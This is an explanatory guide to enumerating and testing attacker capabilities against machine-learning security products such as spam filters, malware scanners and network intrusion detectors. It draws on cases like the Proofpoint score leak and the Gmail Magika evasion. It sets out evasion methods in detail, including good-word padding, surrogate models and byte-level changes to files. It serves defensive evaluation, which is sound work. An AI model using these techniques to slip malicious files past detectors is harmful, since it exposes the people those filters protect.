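# Listing and testing attacker capabilities against machine-learning security products

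## Learned security products and the ways they are attacked

A learned security product is a security tool whose verdict depends at least partly on a model trained from data. Older tools relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write after seeing an attack. Signatures need constant updating and cope badly with files that nobody has catalogued. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains that malware detection moved towards machine learning for these reasons. A model trained on many known examples can flag a new file because it resembles old malicious ones, but an attacker can also study that resemblance and try to change it.

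The part of the product that labels things malicious or benign is the detector, and whatever it judges is a sample. Products differ mostly in what their samples are:

- Malware scanners judge files, usually before anyone opens them.
- Email and phishing filters judge messages, using the text together with links, scripts and attachments.
- Network intrusion detectors judge traffic, either single packets or flows (summaries of one connection).
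- Endpoint monitors judge what programs and users do on a laptop or server, often by learning what is normal there and flagging departures from it.
- Language-model alert triage sits behind the other tools: a large language model reads the alerts they raise and summarises, ranks or closes them before a human analyst looks.

Attackers were adapting to automated defences well before machine learning arrived. *AI for Security* (Rhode, 2023) notes that automated phishing filters are old enough for attackers to be used to changing tactics to evade them. The resulting change in malicious and benign samples over time is called drift, and it makes a model that isn't updated steadily less accurate.

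The example throughout is a fictional email attachment scanner at a company's mail gateway. It gives each attachment a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the file if the score is above a threshold. The vendor ships a retrained model once a month.

Real email filters face attacks that change from month to month. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), HTML and PDF files together made up roughly 60–70% of malicious payloads each month that quarter, and 94–96% of all payloads were designed to steal passwords rather than deliver malware. Malicious calendar invitations were still a small share, but they nearly quadrupled in June, so a model trained on May's mail would have had far fewer examples of them than arrived the next month.

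### One attachment through the pipeline

Suppose someone sends an employee a PDF that poses as an invoice and links to a fake sign-in page. The gateway collects the message and passes the attachment to the scanner, where a parser splits the file into text, links, images and embedded scripts. If the parser reads the file differently from the program in which the employee will open it, some content may never reach the model. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) names imprecise parsing as a way for an attacker to hide malicious content.

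Feature extraction then turns the parsed file into numbers called features, such as how many links it has, whether it contains a script, and how often certain words occur. Most malware detectors get their features by static analysis, which reads a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file and records what it does, which reveals more but takes more time and computing power. The model takes the features and returns a score, say 0.93. If the threshold is 0.90, the product blocks the file, whereas it would have delivered a file scoring 0.88 to the employee.

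An analyst then reviews blocked files that recipients complain about and delivered files that employees report, and records a verdict on each. Those verdicts, with fresh samples from elsewhere, become labelled data for next month's retraining. The labels are sometimes wrong. Many teams take them from VirusTotal, a service that scans an uploaded file with many antivirus engines, and Arp and colleagues warn that its results are not always consistent.

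The attacker can therefore affect this pipeline twice, because the product classifies the invoice today and may train on it by the end of the month.

### Why false alarms limit every defence

Two numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold: the detection rate, which is the share of malicious samples it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of benign samples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

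Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms when most files are benign. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files at that rate and, as in an example from Arp and colleagues, there is one malicious file for every hundred benign ones. A batch of 10,100 attachments then contains 100 malicious files and 10,000 benign ones. The detector blocks 99 of the malicious files and 100 of the benign ones, so slightly more than half of the files it blocks are benign.

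The base rate, the share of samples that are malicious, varies widely between products. Kaspersky (2026), a security vendor, classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam, so spam filters work with a high base rate. In intrusion detection, the base rate is very low. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation with two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 meant that only 66% of alarms were genuine. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered that share only to 58%, so it depended mostly on the false alarm rate.

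Base rates also differ within a single mailbox. In January 2026 the email security firm Barracuda found over 10% of HTML attachments to be malicious (Digitalisation World, *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*, 2026). At a base rate of one in ten, the detector from the calculation above would raise 90 false alarms for every 990 correct ones, which an analyst team could tolerate.

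The need to keep false positives low limits how a defender can respond to attackers. Lowering the threshold catches a modified attack that scores just under it, but also blocks more legitimate invoices. Any other defence that makes the detector more likely to flag an input also adds false positives, which count toward the same small limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at which the tester measured it.

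### Good words

In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how much an attacker could weaken a spam filter by adding words to messages. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* is one of the early experiments in the field and still one of the clearest, because the filters were simple enough to understand.

They tested two kinds, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and compare the total with a threshold. For naive Bayes, the total is

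log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

where the sum runs over the filter's features, which are mostly words. A word that is commoner in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative weight and pulls the total down. The spammer can leave the sales pitch exactly as it was and append enough "good words" to drag the message under the threshold.

Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the threshold so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed part of this high rate to users' labelling mistakes. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to beat. They then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. One attacker had no access to the filter and guessed good words from public text and spam archives. Others could send test messages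 and see whether the filter blocked them.

| Attacker's access | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Can test; takes the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Can test; searches for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

In ordinary testing, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. It also held up better against an attacker who could only guess. Once the attacker could send test messages, naive Bayes held up better, and nine words were enough to get half the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on what the attacker can do.

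The query budget, which is the number of samples an attacker may submit to the real detector and see a result for, also matters. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Under the best-words attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After they retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much as they had originally. This is somewhat encouraging for a product with monthly updates, but the retest used the same lists of good words, so it shows recovery only from a known attack. An attacker could still look for new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" retraining is faster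 than finding them.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies the attacker a defender has in mind. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first appeared in a journal in 2014) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and later work still uses this scheme.

The attacker's goal covers what they want to break and how selectively, such as getting one file to one accountant or flooding the analysts with false alarms. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and any feedback the product gives. Capability is the attacker's control over data. It covers whether they can affect training or only the samples that the finished model judges, how many samples they can affect, and which features they can change, and how far, before the malicious file stops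 working.

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to answer these questions before deployment and simulate the attacks that follow from the answers, because standard testing doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the detector. It holds back part of the collected data and assumes that future samples will come from the same distribution, an assumption that such attackers break.

One threat model for the attachment scanner might describe an attacker who wants to get a single password-stealing PDF to the finance department. She knows which product the company uses but has never seen the model. She can change anything in the PDF as long as the link still works, and she can send fifty trial files to a mailbox behind the same scanner and see which ones arrive.

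In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious sample so that the detector classifies it as benign. Examples include good-word attacks and the bypass that researchers found for the security company Cylance's malware model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker influences the training data or labels so that the model trained on them makes errors. These errors need not be missed attacks. Blaine Nelson and co-authors showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter unusable.

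Model extraction means using access to a model to learn about its internals. Lowd and Meek studied an early form of it in *Adversarial Learning*, where the task was to learn enough about a classifier to construct attacks on it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who lacks the real model and trains a surrogate, or stand-in, on similar data. She can then use the surrogate to work out which changes might evade detection, and try the result on the real detector. If the real detector will label her data, training on those labels makes the surrogate a closer copy.

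An attacker with full knowledge of the model's internals has white-box access, and one who sees only its outputs has black-box access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, calls everything between the two gray-box. Black-box attacks are more realistic for most outsiders, but Arp and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers where possible, on the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is known. Testers use white-box attacks to look for the worst case, and black-box attacks with a stated query budget to estimate what a particular outsider could manage.

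### Numbers and files

White-box access lets an attacker calculate which features to change, but to attack a security product she still has to send a file with those changes.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account, which distinguishes the problem space from the feature space. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as PDFs, programs or network traffic. The feature space is the set of lists of numbers that the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its features x, so that φ(z) = x. For software, φ generally cannot be inverted, because several files can share the same features and some lists of numbers correspond to no file. Biggio and colleagues noted in their evasion study that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF, and that adding content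 may change several features at once.

A test that only alters feature values may therefore count evasions that no working file could produce, and it may miss real ones because such tests often allow only small changes. That limit comes from image recognition, where a large change would be visible. An attacker can add pages of harmless text to a PDF without facing that limit, as long as the link still works and the recipient still takes the file for an invoice.

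### "Resists adversarial attacks"

A vendor who writes that a product "resists adversarial attacks" could mean that it withstood an attacker who appended random dictionary words, which made Lowd and Meek's messages look *more* like spam. The vendor could also mean that it withstood an attacker with the full model and tens of thousands of queries. A buyer cannot tell which the vendor means, and no test could show the claim to be false.

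Researchers have been careless about threat models too. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on learned security systems from the field's leading conferences and found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

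The remedy is to name capabilities one at a time. From here on, a capability means one concrete thing an attacker can do to the product or its inputs, stated so that someone can test it. This definition is narrower than Biggio, Fumera and Roli's, and it covers what the attacker can learn as well as what she can change. Published taxonomies supply useful headings, but a heading such as "evasion" is too broad to test. A testable statement would be "an outside sender can add any amount of text to a PDF without breaking its link" or "an outside sender can submit fifty files a day and learn which ones the scanner blocked". A capability list is a defender's written record of such statements, with the evidence, test and priority for each.

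## Recording what an attacker can reach, know and query

A capability list starts with a diagram of the whole product, because an attacker can sometimes get a file past a detector without fooling its model. In January 2020 the email security company Proofpoint (2020) disclosed that a message with a malformed MIME structure (the format that packs text and attachments into one email) could get a malicious attachment past its scanning and file-blocking rules. *CVE-2019-19680* (2020), the record of the flaw published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10. In March a separate report described how outsiders could copy the company's spam model. Proofpoint rated that flaw 3.7, so a team that listed only attacks on the model would have missed the more serious problem.

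### Marking what an outsider can touch

For the fictional attachment scanner, the drawing follows one file from the internet to the inbox and on into next month's training data. Beside each part, the defender writes what an outside sender can do to it:

- The mail parser unpacks whatever the sender wrote, so she controls its input completely.
- The allowlist names senders whose attachments skip the scanner. She can't edit it, but she may be able to send from a hijacked supplier account that is on it.
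- The file-type router decides whether a file goes to the PDF scanner, the Office scanner or some other one. It uses the file's name and bytes, and she chooses both.
- The feature extractor and the model work on content she wrote.
- The company's administrator sets the threshold. She can't change it herself, though a flood of false alarms might persuade the administrator to raise it.
- Bounce messages, headers and quarantine notices carry information out of the product, and some of it may reach her.
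- The analysts' review queue supplies samples and labels for retraining, and some of those samples are hers.
- The update channel delivers the new model each month. To tamper with it, she would have to break into the vendor or the download path.

The drawing should also show the parts an outsider can't reach and why, because the reason may stop being true. For example, if the vendor has only run the model on its own servers, outsiders have no copy to study, but they could get one once the vendor ships a version for laptops.

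### What goes into an entry

Each mark on the drawing becomes one or more entries in the capability list. Each entry has nine fields, filled in here for the attacker from the earlier threat model, who wants to get a password-stealing PDF to the finance department.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part of the product under attack | The PDF model and its feature extractor |
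| Action | What the attacker does, in one sentence | Adds any amount of text to a PDF without breaking its link |
| Precondition | What must already be true | She has a mailbox behind the same scanner |
| Knowledge | What she knows about the component | The product's name, but no features or weights |
| Feedback | What she learns after each attempt | Whether the file arrived |
| Budget | How many attempts, over what time | Fifty files in total |
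| Evidence | Why the defender believes all this | Staff padded a PDF and its link still worked; spammers have long padded messages |
| Test | How to check whether the product withstands it | Pad a fixed set of blocked PDFs and count how many get through within fifty attempts each |
| Owner | Who runs the test and keeps the entry current | A named detection engineer |

Knowledge and preconditions are easy to confuse. The mailbox is a precondition because the attacker must obtain it, and the company could take it away by closing unused trial accounts. The company can't remove her knowledge of the product's name by changing a setting.

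The evidence field needs a scale, or a remark in a blog post will look as solid as a documented break-in. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that labels the maturity of a technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A defender could use the same words for an attack that ought to work, one that somebody has shown working, and one that real attackers have used.

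If nobody can fill in the test field, the action is probably too vague. For example, a tester given "Uses AI to evade the scanner" wouldn't know what to change or when to stop.

### Finding the entries nobody thought of

A team working from memory tends to list the attacks it has already suffered. Four published schemes help correct this, each for different fields of the entry.

The NIST taxonomy is the broadest. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Their index gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. A defender can write these identifiers beside the matching entries in their own list, then check which identifiers are left over. For the attachment scanner, one of these might be NISTAML.014, energy-latency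 attacks, which make a model slow or expensive to run. If the gateway delivers a file when its scan times out, an attacker can get the file through by slowing the scanner down. Vassilev and colleagues call their terminology a starting point and don't claim that it is exhaustive, so a list that covers every identifier may still be incomplete.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own scheme in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, it has seven attack classes. Two of them, model characterisation and model inversion, extract information from a model. Two interfere with training, either through the data or through the training process, and the other three manipulate the model's inputs, its stored files or the hardware it runs on. The scheme links each class to one or more of eight goals, which include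 reconnaissance, wasting resources, evading detection and gaining wider access to a system. The scheme is most useful for examining the update channel and the machines the model runs on, because an attacker who replaces the model file or tampers with the hardware doesn't need a specially crafted PDF. The goals also help a defender consider an attacker's motive, since someone who only wants to know which product a company runs will behave differently from someone trying to deliver malware.

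Both schemes are better at suggesting entries than at filling in the knowledge field. For that, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm she can use as a stand-in for the real one.
- Instances: which labelled training samples she has.
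- Leverage: which features she can change.

If a sample is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the first dimension is the set R of features the attacker can read, and the last is the set W of features she can write. R and W can differ. She may know that the scanner uses the sender's reputation but be unable to improve hers, so that feature is in R but not in W. She may also change features she doesn't know about, because adding text to a PDF changes every feature the vendor computes from the text. Suciu and colleagues point out that the features she can't change sometimes cancel out the effect of those she can.

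Suciu and colleagues also argue that researchers had been withholding the wrong information from their simulated attackers. Studies of black-box attacks often assumed that the attacker knew all the features but not the learning algorithm. Security companies, however, tend to build detectors with a publicly known design and keep some features secret. When they limited the attacker along several dimensions at once, an existing evasion attack worked less well than earlier tests had suggested. So when a defender cites a published attack as evidence, it is worth checking what its attacker knew on each of the four dimensions, including any the researchers never mentioned.

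FAIL has no dimension for feedback and treats the number of queries as one of the attacker's budget limits. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) include feedback among five attacker "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, an oracle (a way to submit inputs and see the detector's output), and the ability to change either real traffic or only feature values. They judge how feasible each power is, separately for commercial detectors and ones built in-house. In the attacks they consider most realistic, the attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

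These judgements don't apply directly to an email scanner. Apruzzese and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over a machine inside the network and is trying to stay hidden, so every test she runs may expose her. Anyone can send an email from outside, and losing a throwaway account matters little to the attacker. The five powers are still the right things to ask about, but the defender has to redo the feasibility ratings for each product.

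### From silence to a score

Feedback is whatever the attacker learns about the verdict on a sample she submitted. More detailed feedback lets her do more with the same number of queries.

Network intrusion detectors often give attackers no feedback. Only administrators see the alerts, so an attacker has to guess what the detector flagged, but guessing can be enough. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which the attacker knew only some of the features the detector used and changed the contents of her traffic without seeing any results. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%.

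She learns slightly more from a delayed block. Suppose her connection works for three days and then stops. An analyst may have acted on an alert, or somebody may have reinstalled the laptop. Even if she is sure the detector caused the block, she doesn't know which of the changes she made that week triggered it.

An attacker can get a yes/no label from a product that blocks automatically by checking what arrived. Anyone with a mailbox behind the attachment scanner can do this. The phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser exposed more, as Apruzzese and colleagues recount, because it ran on the user's own computer. Anyone could build and visit as many web pages as they liked and see whether the browser raised a warning. Researchers who did this worked out the learning algorithm, its parameters and the most important features. They then disguised a page so that its phishing score fell from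 0.99 to 0.45.

If the company uses a commercial detector, an attacker can also buy a copy and test against it in private, with no query limit and no analyst watching. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would do this, since they would have to find out which product the target uses, pay for it and imitate the target's network. The company's settings may also differ from those of the purchased copy. For a commercial product, the defender should write one entry for the live system, with little feedback and a low query limit, and another for a purchased copy.

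A numeric score is the most informative feedback on the scale because it lets the attacker see whether a change helped even when the file is still blocked. If the threshold is 0.90 and a change lowers a PDF's score from 0.97 to 0.93, the PDF is still blocked, but the attacker can see that it is closer to getting through.

For a filter that adds up word weights, like Lowd and Meek's, the advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose a message's score is

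s(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. Sending the same message with and without word i gives two scores, and the difference between them is exactly wᵢ. With n words to investigate, n + 1 messages reveal every weight. With labels alone, most such pairs reveal nothing, because the filter blocks both messages or delivers both. Lowd and Meek's attackers, who saw only labels, needed thousands of test messages.

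### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

Proofpoint's email filter accidentally exposed its scores in email headers. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect those scores to build a "copy-cat" model, then study the copy to write emails that would score better. The scores would serve as labelled data for the copy, which this report calls a surrogate.

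The headers could reach outsiders because of how some customers had set up their mail. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the product added a header with spam-scoring details to messages. If the filter passed on a message for an address that didn't exist, a downstream mail server could return it to the sender with the header still attached. This gave the sender a number from inside the spam engine, when they should have learned at most that the address was wrong.

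Proofpoint argued that this mattered less than it seemed. The leaked number was an interim score from one engine, MLX, and the product didn't use it directly to block spam. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which would make a copy trained on old scores unreliable. The company said it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that MLX played no part in detecting malware.

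These points are reasonable, but they come from the vendor, which has the most to lose, and the same document lists every version of the product as affected. Neither that document nor the vulnerability record gives the number of improved emails that got through. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders could obtain scores and train a surrogate, but weak evidence of how well the surrogate worked against the complete product. A defender should list building a surrogate and using it to evade the complete product as separate entries, each with its own test.

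Customers could fix the leak by rejecting mail for nonexistent addresses before it reached another server, or by no longer adding the header. Proofpoint said that removing the header had no effect on how well the product worked. Neither fix required retraining the model. Someone drawing a diagram of the product could have found the problem by tracing where each score goes after the model produces it.

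### Gmail's file-type router

The best-documented attack on an overlooked component is in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, attacked the model Gmail uses to choose which malware scanner should examine an attachment. They had the Gmail team's permission.

Gmail can't run every advanced scanner on every attachment, so it first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of the file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Magika was more accurate than the older rule-based tools, and Google reported that it let specialised scanners examine 11% more files. Its developers had said openly that they hadn't designed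 it to resist attack, but Gmail used it alongside other checks and came to depend on it for some file types.

An attacker who gets Magika to misclassify a PDF as a Windows program can have it sent to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs, so she doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, which is harder.

Google had also released Magika as open source. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the same version, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had the weights of a model used in Gmail's defences, and could plan a white-box attack without breaking into Google's systems.

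The experiment used ten files of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, 1,130 in all. The attack used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, to find the bytes that most affected its output. It then tried replacements for those bytes and kept the best one, repeating the process until the model misclassified the file.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files given the wrong type |
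|---|---|---|
| The production weights, ignoring whether files still open | 5 | 90% |
| The production weights, keeping files valid (seven formats) | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute, trained separately from the target | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes, against the defence Google later deployed | 50 | 20% |

The 13-byte result is the one that matters for real files. It covers PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF (the Linux program format). The attack changed only bytes that the format leaves free, such as comments. Office files needed the most changes. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack always succeeded on all seven formats.

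These percentages measure how many files Magika mislabelled, not how much malware got through Gmail. Most of the 1,130 files were included only to represent their type. As a proof of concept against the complete system, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. It arrived and opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

The researchers had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, to get past the signature check, and then alter it further to fool the older file-type tools. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Many computers can't automatically open a file without an extension, and a recipient may hesitate to try, so the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it.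 The experiment shows that a route past the specialised scanner existed, but gives little indication of how often real attackers could have used it.

Retraining the model and keeping the new weights private gives only limited protection. An attack built on a single substitute model still worked on 35% of files with ten bytes changed, and when the attacker built it to fool several substitutes at once, the success rate rose back towards the white-box level. Nasr and colleagues also tried hiding which parts of the file the model reads. An attacker who trained enough substitutes with different guesses about those parts again had a success rate above 90%, and could save computing power by sending probe files to narrow down the guesses.

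They also tested adversarial training, which means training the model on samples modified to evade it. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed fifteen. At Gmail's volume of mail, even the smaller loss affects many people.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. More rounds would hide the input better but also destroy the patterns the model needs. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence fits the cryptographic principle, which Arp and colleagues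 recommended to testers, that a design can be public as long as the key stays secret.

Having to change 50 bytes is not a large obstacle for an attacker. Nasr and colleagues note that the number of changed bytes doesn't measure her real effort, since nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF and she can often change a thousand as easily as ten. They also found that enough random changes could still make the defended model misclassify a file. The defence mainly removes the benefit of having the public version. An attacker can still query Gmail many times or steal the key, so a capability list for Gmail would replace the entry "has the production weights" with separate entries for these two capabilities.

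### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

Researchers who study network intrusion detection tend to doubt that attackers have full access to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an organisation keeps its detector on a protected machine that few others can contact, and that the code of a commercial product may be unreadable even to someone who gets in. Anyone with enough control to alter the detector could switch it off instead. Suciu and colleagues argue more generally that tests that assume full access can give a misleading picture of the danger, since most security products use proprietary models.

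Even people who accept this disagree about what to assume instead. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects white-box access to network detectors as unrealistic and gives its attacker no knowledge of the features or the model, but lets the attacker query the detector and see its output. This is the oracle power, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider very hard to get in a live network. The paper's average evasion rate of 92.78% is for an attacker with that feedback, so defenders should be cautious about applying it to a detector that gives none.

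In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to network detectors "highly unrealistic" but test with it anyway, reasoning that a detector that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones. They compared about 2,200 model configurations and found that small, shallow networks with around 30 features resisted attacks best. Under a severe attack, fewer than 30% of attempts succeeded against their simple model, compared with more than half against deeper, adversarially trained models.

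The reasoning holds only if the test includes the strongest attacker, and this one may not. elShehaby and Matrawy used three attacks that all rely on the model's gradients, and they attribute part of the simple model's resistance to gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero and can't guide the attacks. An attacker with full access to the model could instead try random changes and keep the ones that help, or build the attack on a surrogate model with usable gradients. The experiment therefore shows resistance to three methods under full access, but not to the worst case. The test is also too harsh in one respect, because the attacks changed feature values directly and no one had to produce working traffic.

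Magika is the strongest evidence against dismissing white-box attacks altogether, since anyone could download the weights of a production model for free. MITRE warns in its catalogue that public AI artifacts may contain parts of the model a company actually uses, and it labels the technique of acquiring them "realized". Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about a detector that a bank builds and runs inside its own network, but their argument is much weaker for a model that ships inside a browser, is installed on every employee's laptop or started as an open-source project.

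The defender of a particular product can mostly determine whether an attacker could get white-box access by finding out where copies of the model exist. For the attachment scanner, suppose the vendor says that the weights never leave its own servers, but that it trained the model by adapting a public one. The white-box entry then stays on the list as a worst case, with "no known copy outside the vendor" in its evidence field. A second entry covers an attacker who downloads the public model and uses it as a surrogate, which requires no break-in.

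## Listing the changes an attacker can make to a sample

No matter how much an attacker learns about a detector, she still has to produce a working file that evades it. The defender should use the action field of the capability list to separate changes that take seconds, such as adding a page of text, from changes that may stop the file from opening, such as rebuilding its internal structure.

### Four conditions for a real attack

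Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on any change to a real sample:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change. She may be able to add code to a program, for example, but have no safe way to remove any.
- Preserved semantics: the sample must still do what she needs. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues settle for a set of tests that the changed sample has to pass.
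- Plausibility: the sample must look ordinary to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever the product does to the sample before the model reads it, such as deleting code that never runs.

Suppose the attacker pads her fake invoice with text from a public report. She can add the text, and the link still opens the fake sign-in page. But an accountant who expects one page may be suspicious of a forty-page file, and if the scanner reads only the first ten pages, most of the padding has no effect. The defender can write a check for each constraint into the test field: open the file, click the link, show the file to a colleague, and run it through the real parser.

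Published attacks don't always meet these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues point to an Android attack that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions the app requests. A defender could find the unused permissions and remove them before running the model. Another attack may have changed what the malware did, which could explain why so many of the modified apps failed to work.

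Their own attack copied working pieces of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. It only added code, so the malware kept its functions. In experiments with a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Each modified app took a few minutes to produce on average.

### From numbers back to a file

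Researchers call the task of finding a real file with a chosen set of feature values the inverse feature-mapping problem.

A toy PDF scanner uses four features: links, pages, words, and words per page. The fake invoice has one link and 60 words on one page, so its features are (1, 1, 60, 60). The attacker calculates that raising only the last number to 300 would bring the score below the threshold. Her target is (1, 1, 60, 300), but no PDF can have those features, because a one-page PDF with 60 words always has 60 words per page.

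She can add 240 words, which gives (1, 1, 300, 300) if they fit on the page. If they run onto a second page, she gets (1, 2, 300, 150). Pierazzi and colleagues call the changes she didn't ask for side-effect features, and write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where T is the change she makes to the file z, x is the list of original features, δ is the change in features she wanted, and η holds the side effects. In the one-page version, δ is (0, 0, 0, 240) and η is (0, 0, 240, 0). The extra 240 in the word count could raise the score or lower it. With a real product she usually can't work this out beforehand, so she has to make the file and see. She might try random changes and keep those that help, or use the model's gradients to choose among changes that she knows are safe.

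Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real file can evade a detector only if some allowed combination of feature values evades it. A tester who could show that no allowed combination does so would therefore have shown that no real file can evade the detector.

Network traffic has the same problem. You et al. note that the average packet length, the longest packet and the number of packets depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one of them freely. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, fooled a detector by altering the gaps between packets, but only while the data stayed in memory. When they saved the traffic as a packet file, the format rounded the times to whole microseconds and required each timestamp to be later than the last, and the detector's scores returned to nearly what they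 had been before the attack.

Bunzel and Siwakoti tested two tools for detecting such manipulation. One caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but they ran it on the in-memory versions, and the attack largely disappeared once they wrote those versions out as packets.

### Adding, rearranging, re-encoding and removing

Pierazzi and colleagues sort changes into additions, removals and modifications, which combine additions and removals. A capability list is more useful if it separates modifications that rearrange content from those that re-encode it, because a defender deals with them differently. The table describes each class and what limits it.

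| Class | Files | Network traffic | Phishing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Extra text, pages or unused code; the format's layout rules limit where it can go | Extra packets or padding; these may upset the rate the attack needs | Harmless text and links; the page must still resemble the site it imitates |
| Rearranging | Moving parts of the file; references to them must still work | Changing the timing or order of packets; the receiver must still accept them | Reordering the page's code; the browser must still display the same page |
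| Re-encoding | Compressing content or swapping in an equivalent instruction; the program must still run | Writing the same request differently; the server must still understand it | Altering a logo or showing text as a picture; the victim must still recognise it |
| Removing | Dropping metadata, a signature or a function; the file may stop working | Sending fewer or smaller packets; the attack may become too weak | Dropping a brand name or a script; the page must still collect the password |

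An attacker can change a Windows program in many ways. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks that add bytes, edit parts of the file that Windows ignores, or shift the program's contents to make space. The file format requires a few header values to stay the same and each section of the program to start at a multiple of a fixed size. Even so, the paper's new attacks got past most of the detectors by changing roughly 2% of the bytes.

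Of these attacks, only those that shifted content worked well against one type of detector. Demetrio and colleagues think this may be because the detector's output depends on where content appears in the file. A defender who had tested only appended bytes would have thought this detector robust, so the list needs separate entries for adding content and rearranging it.

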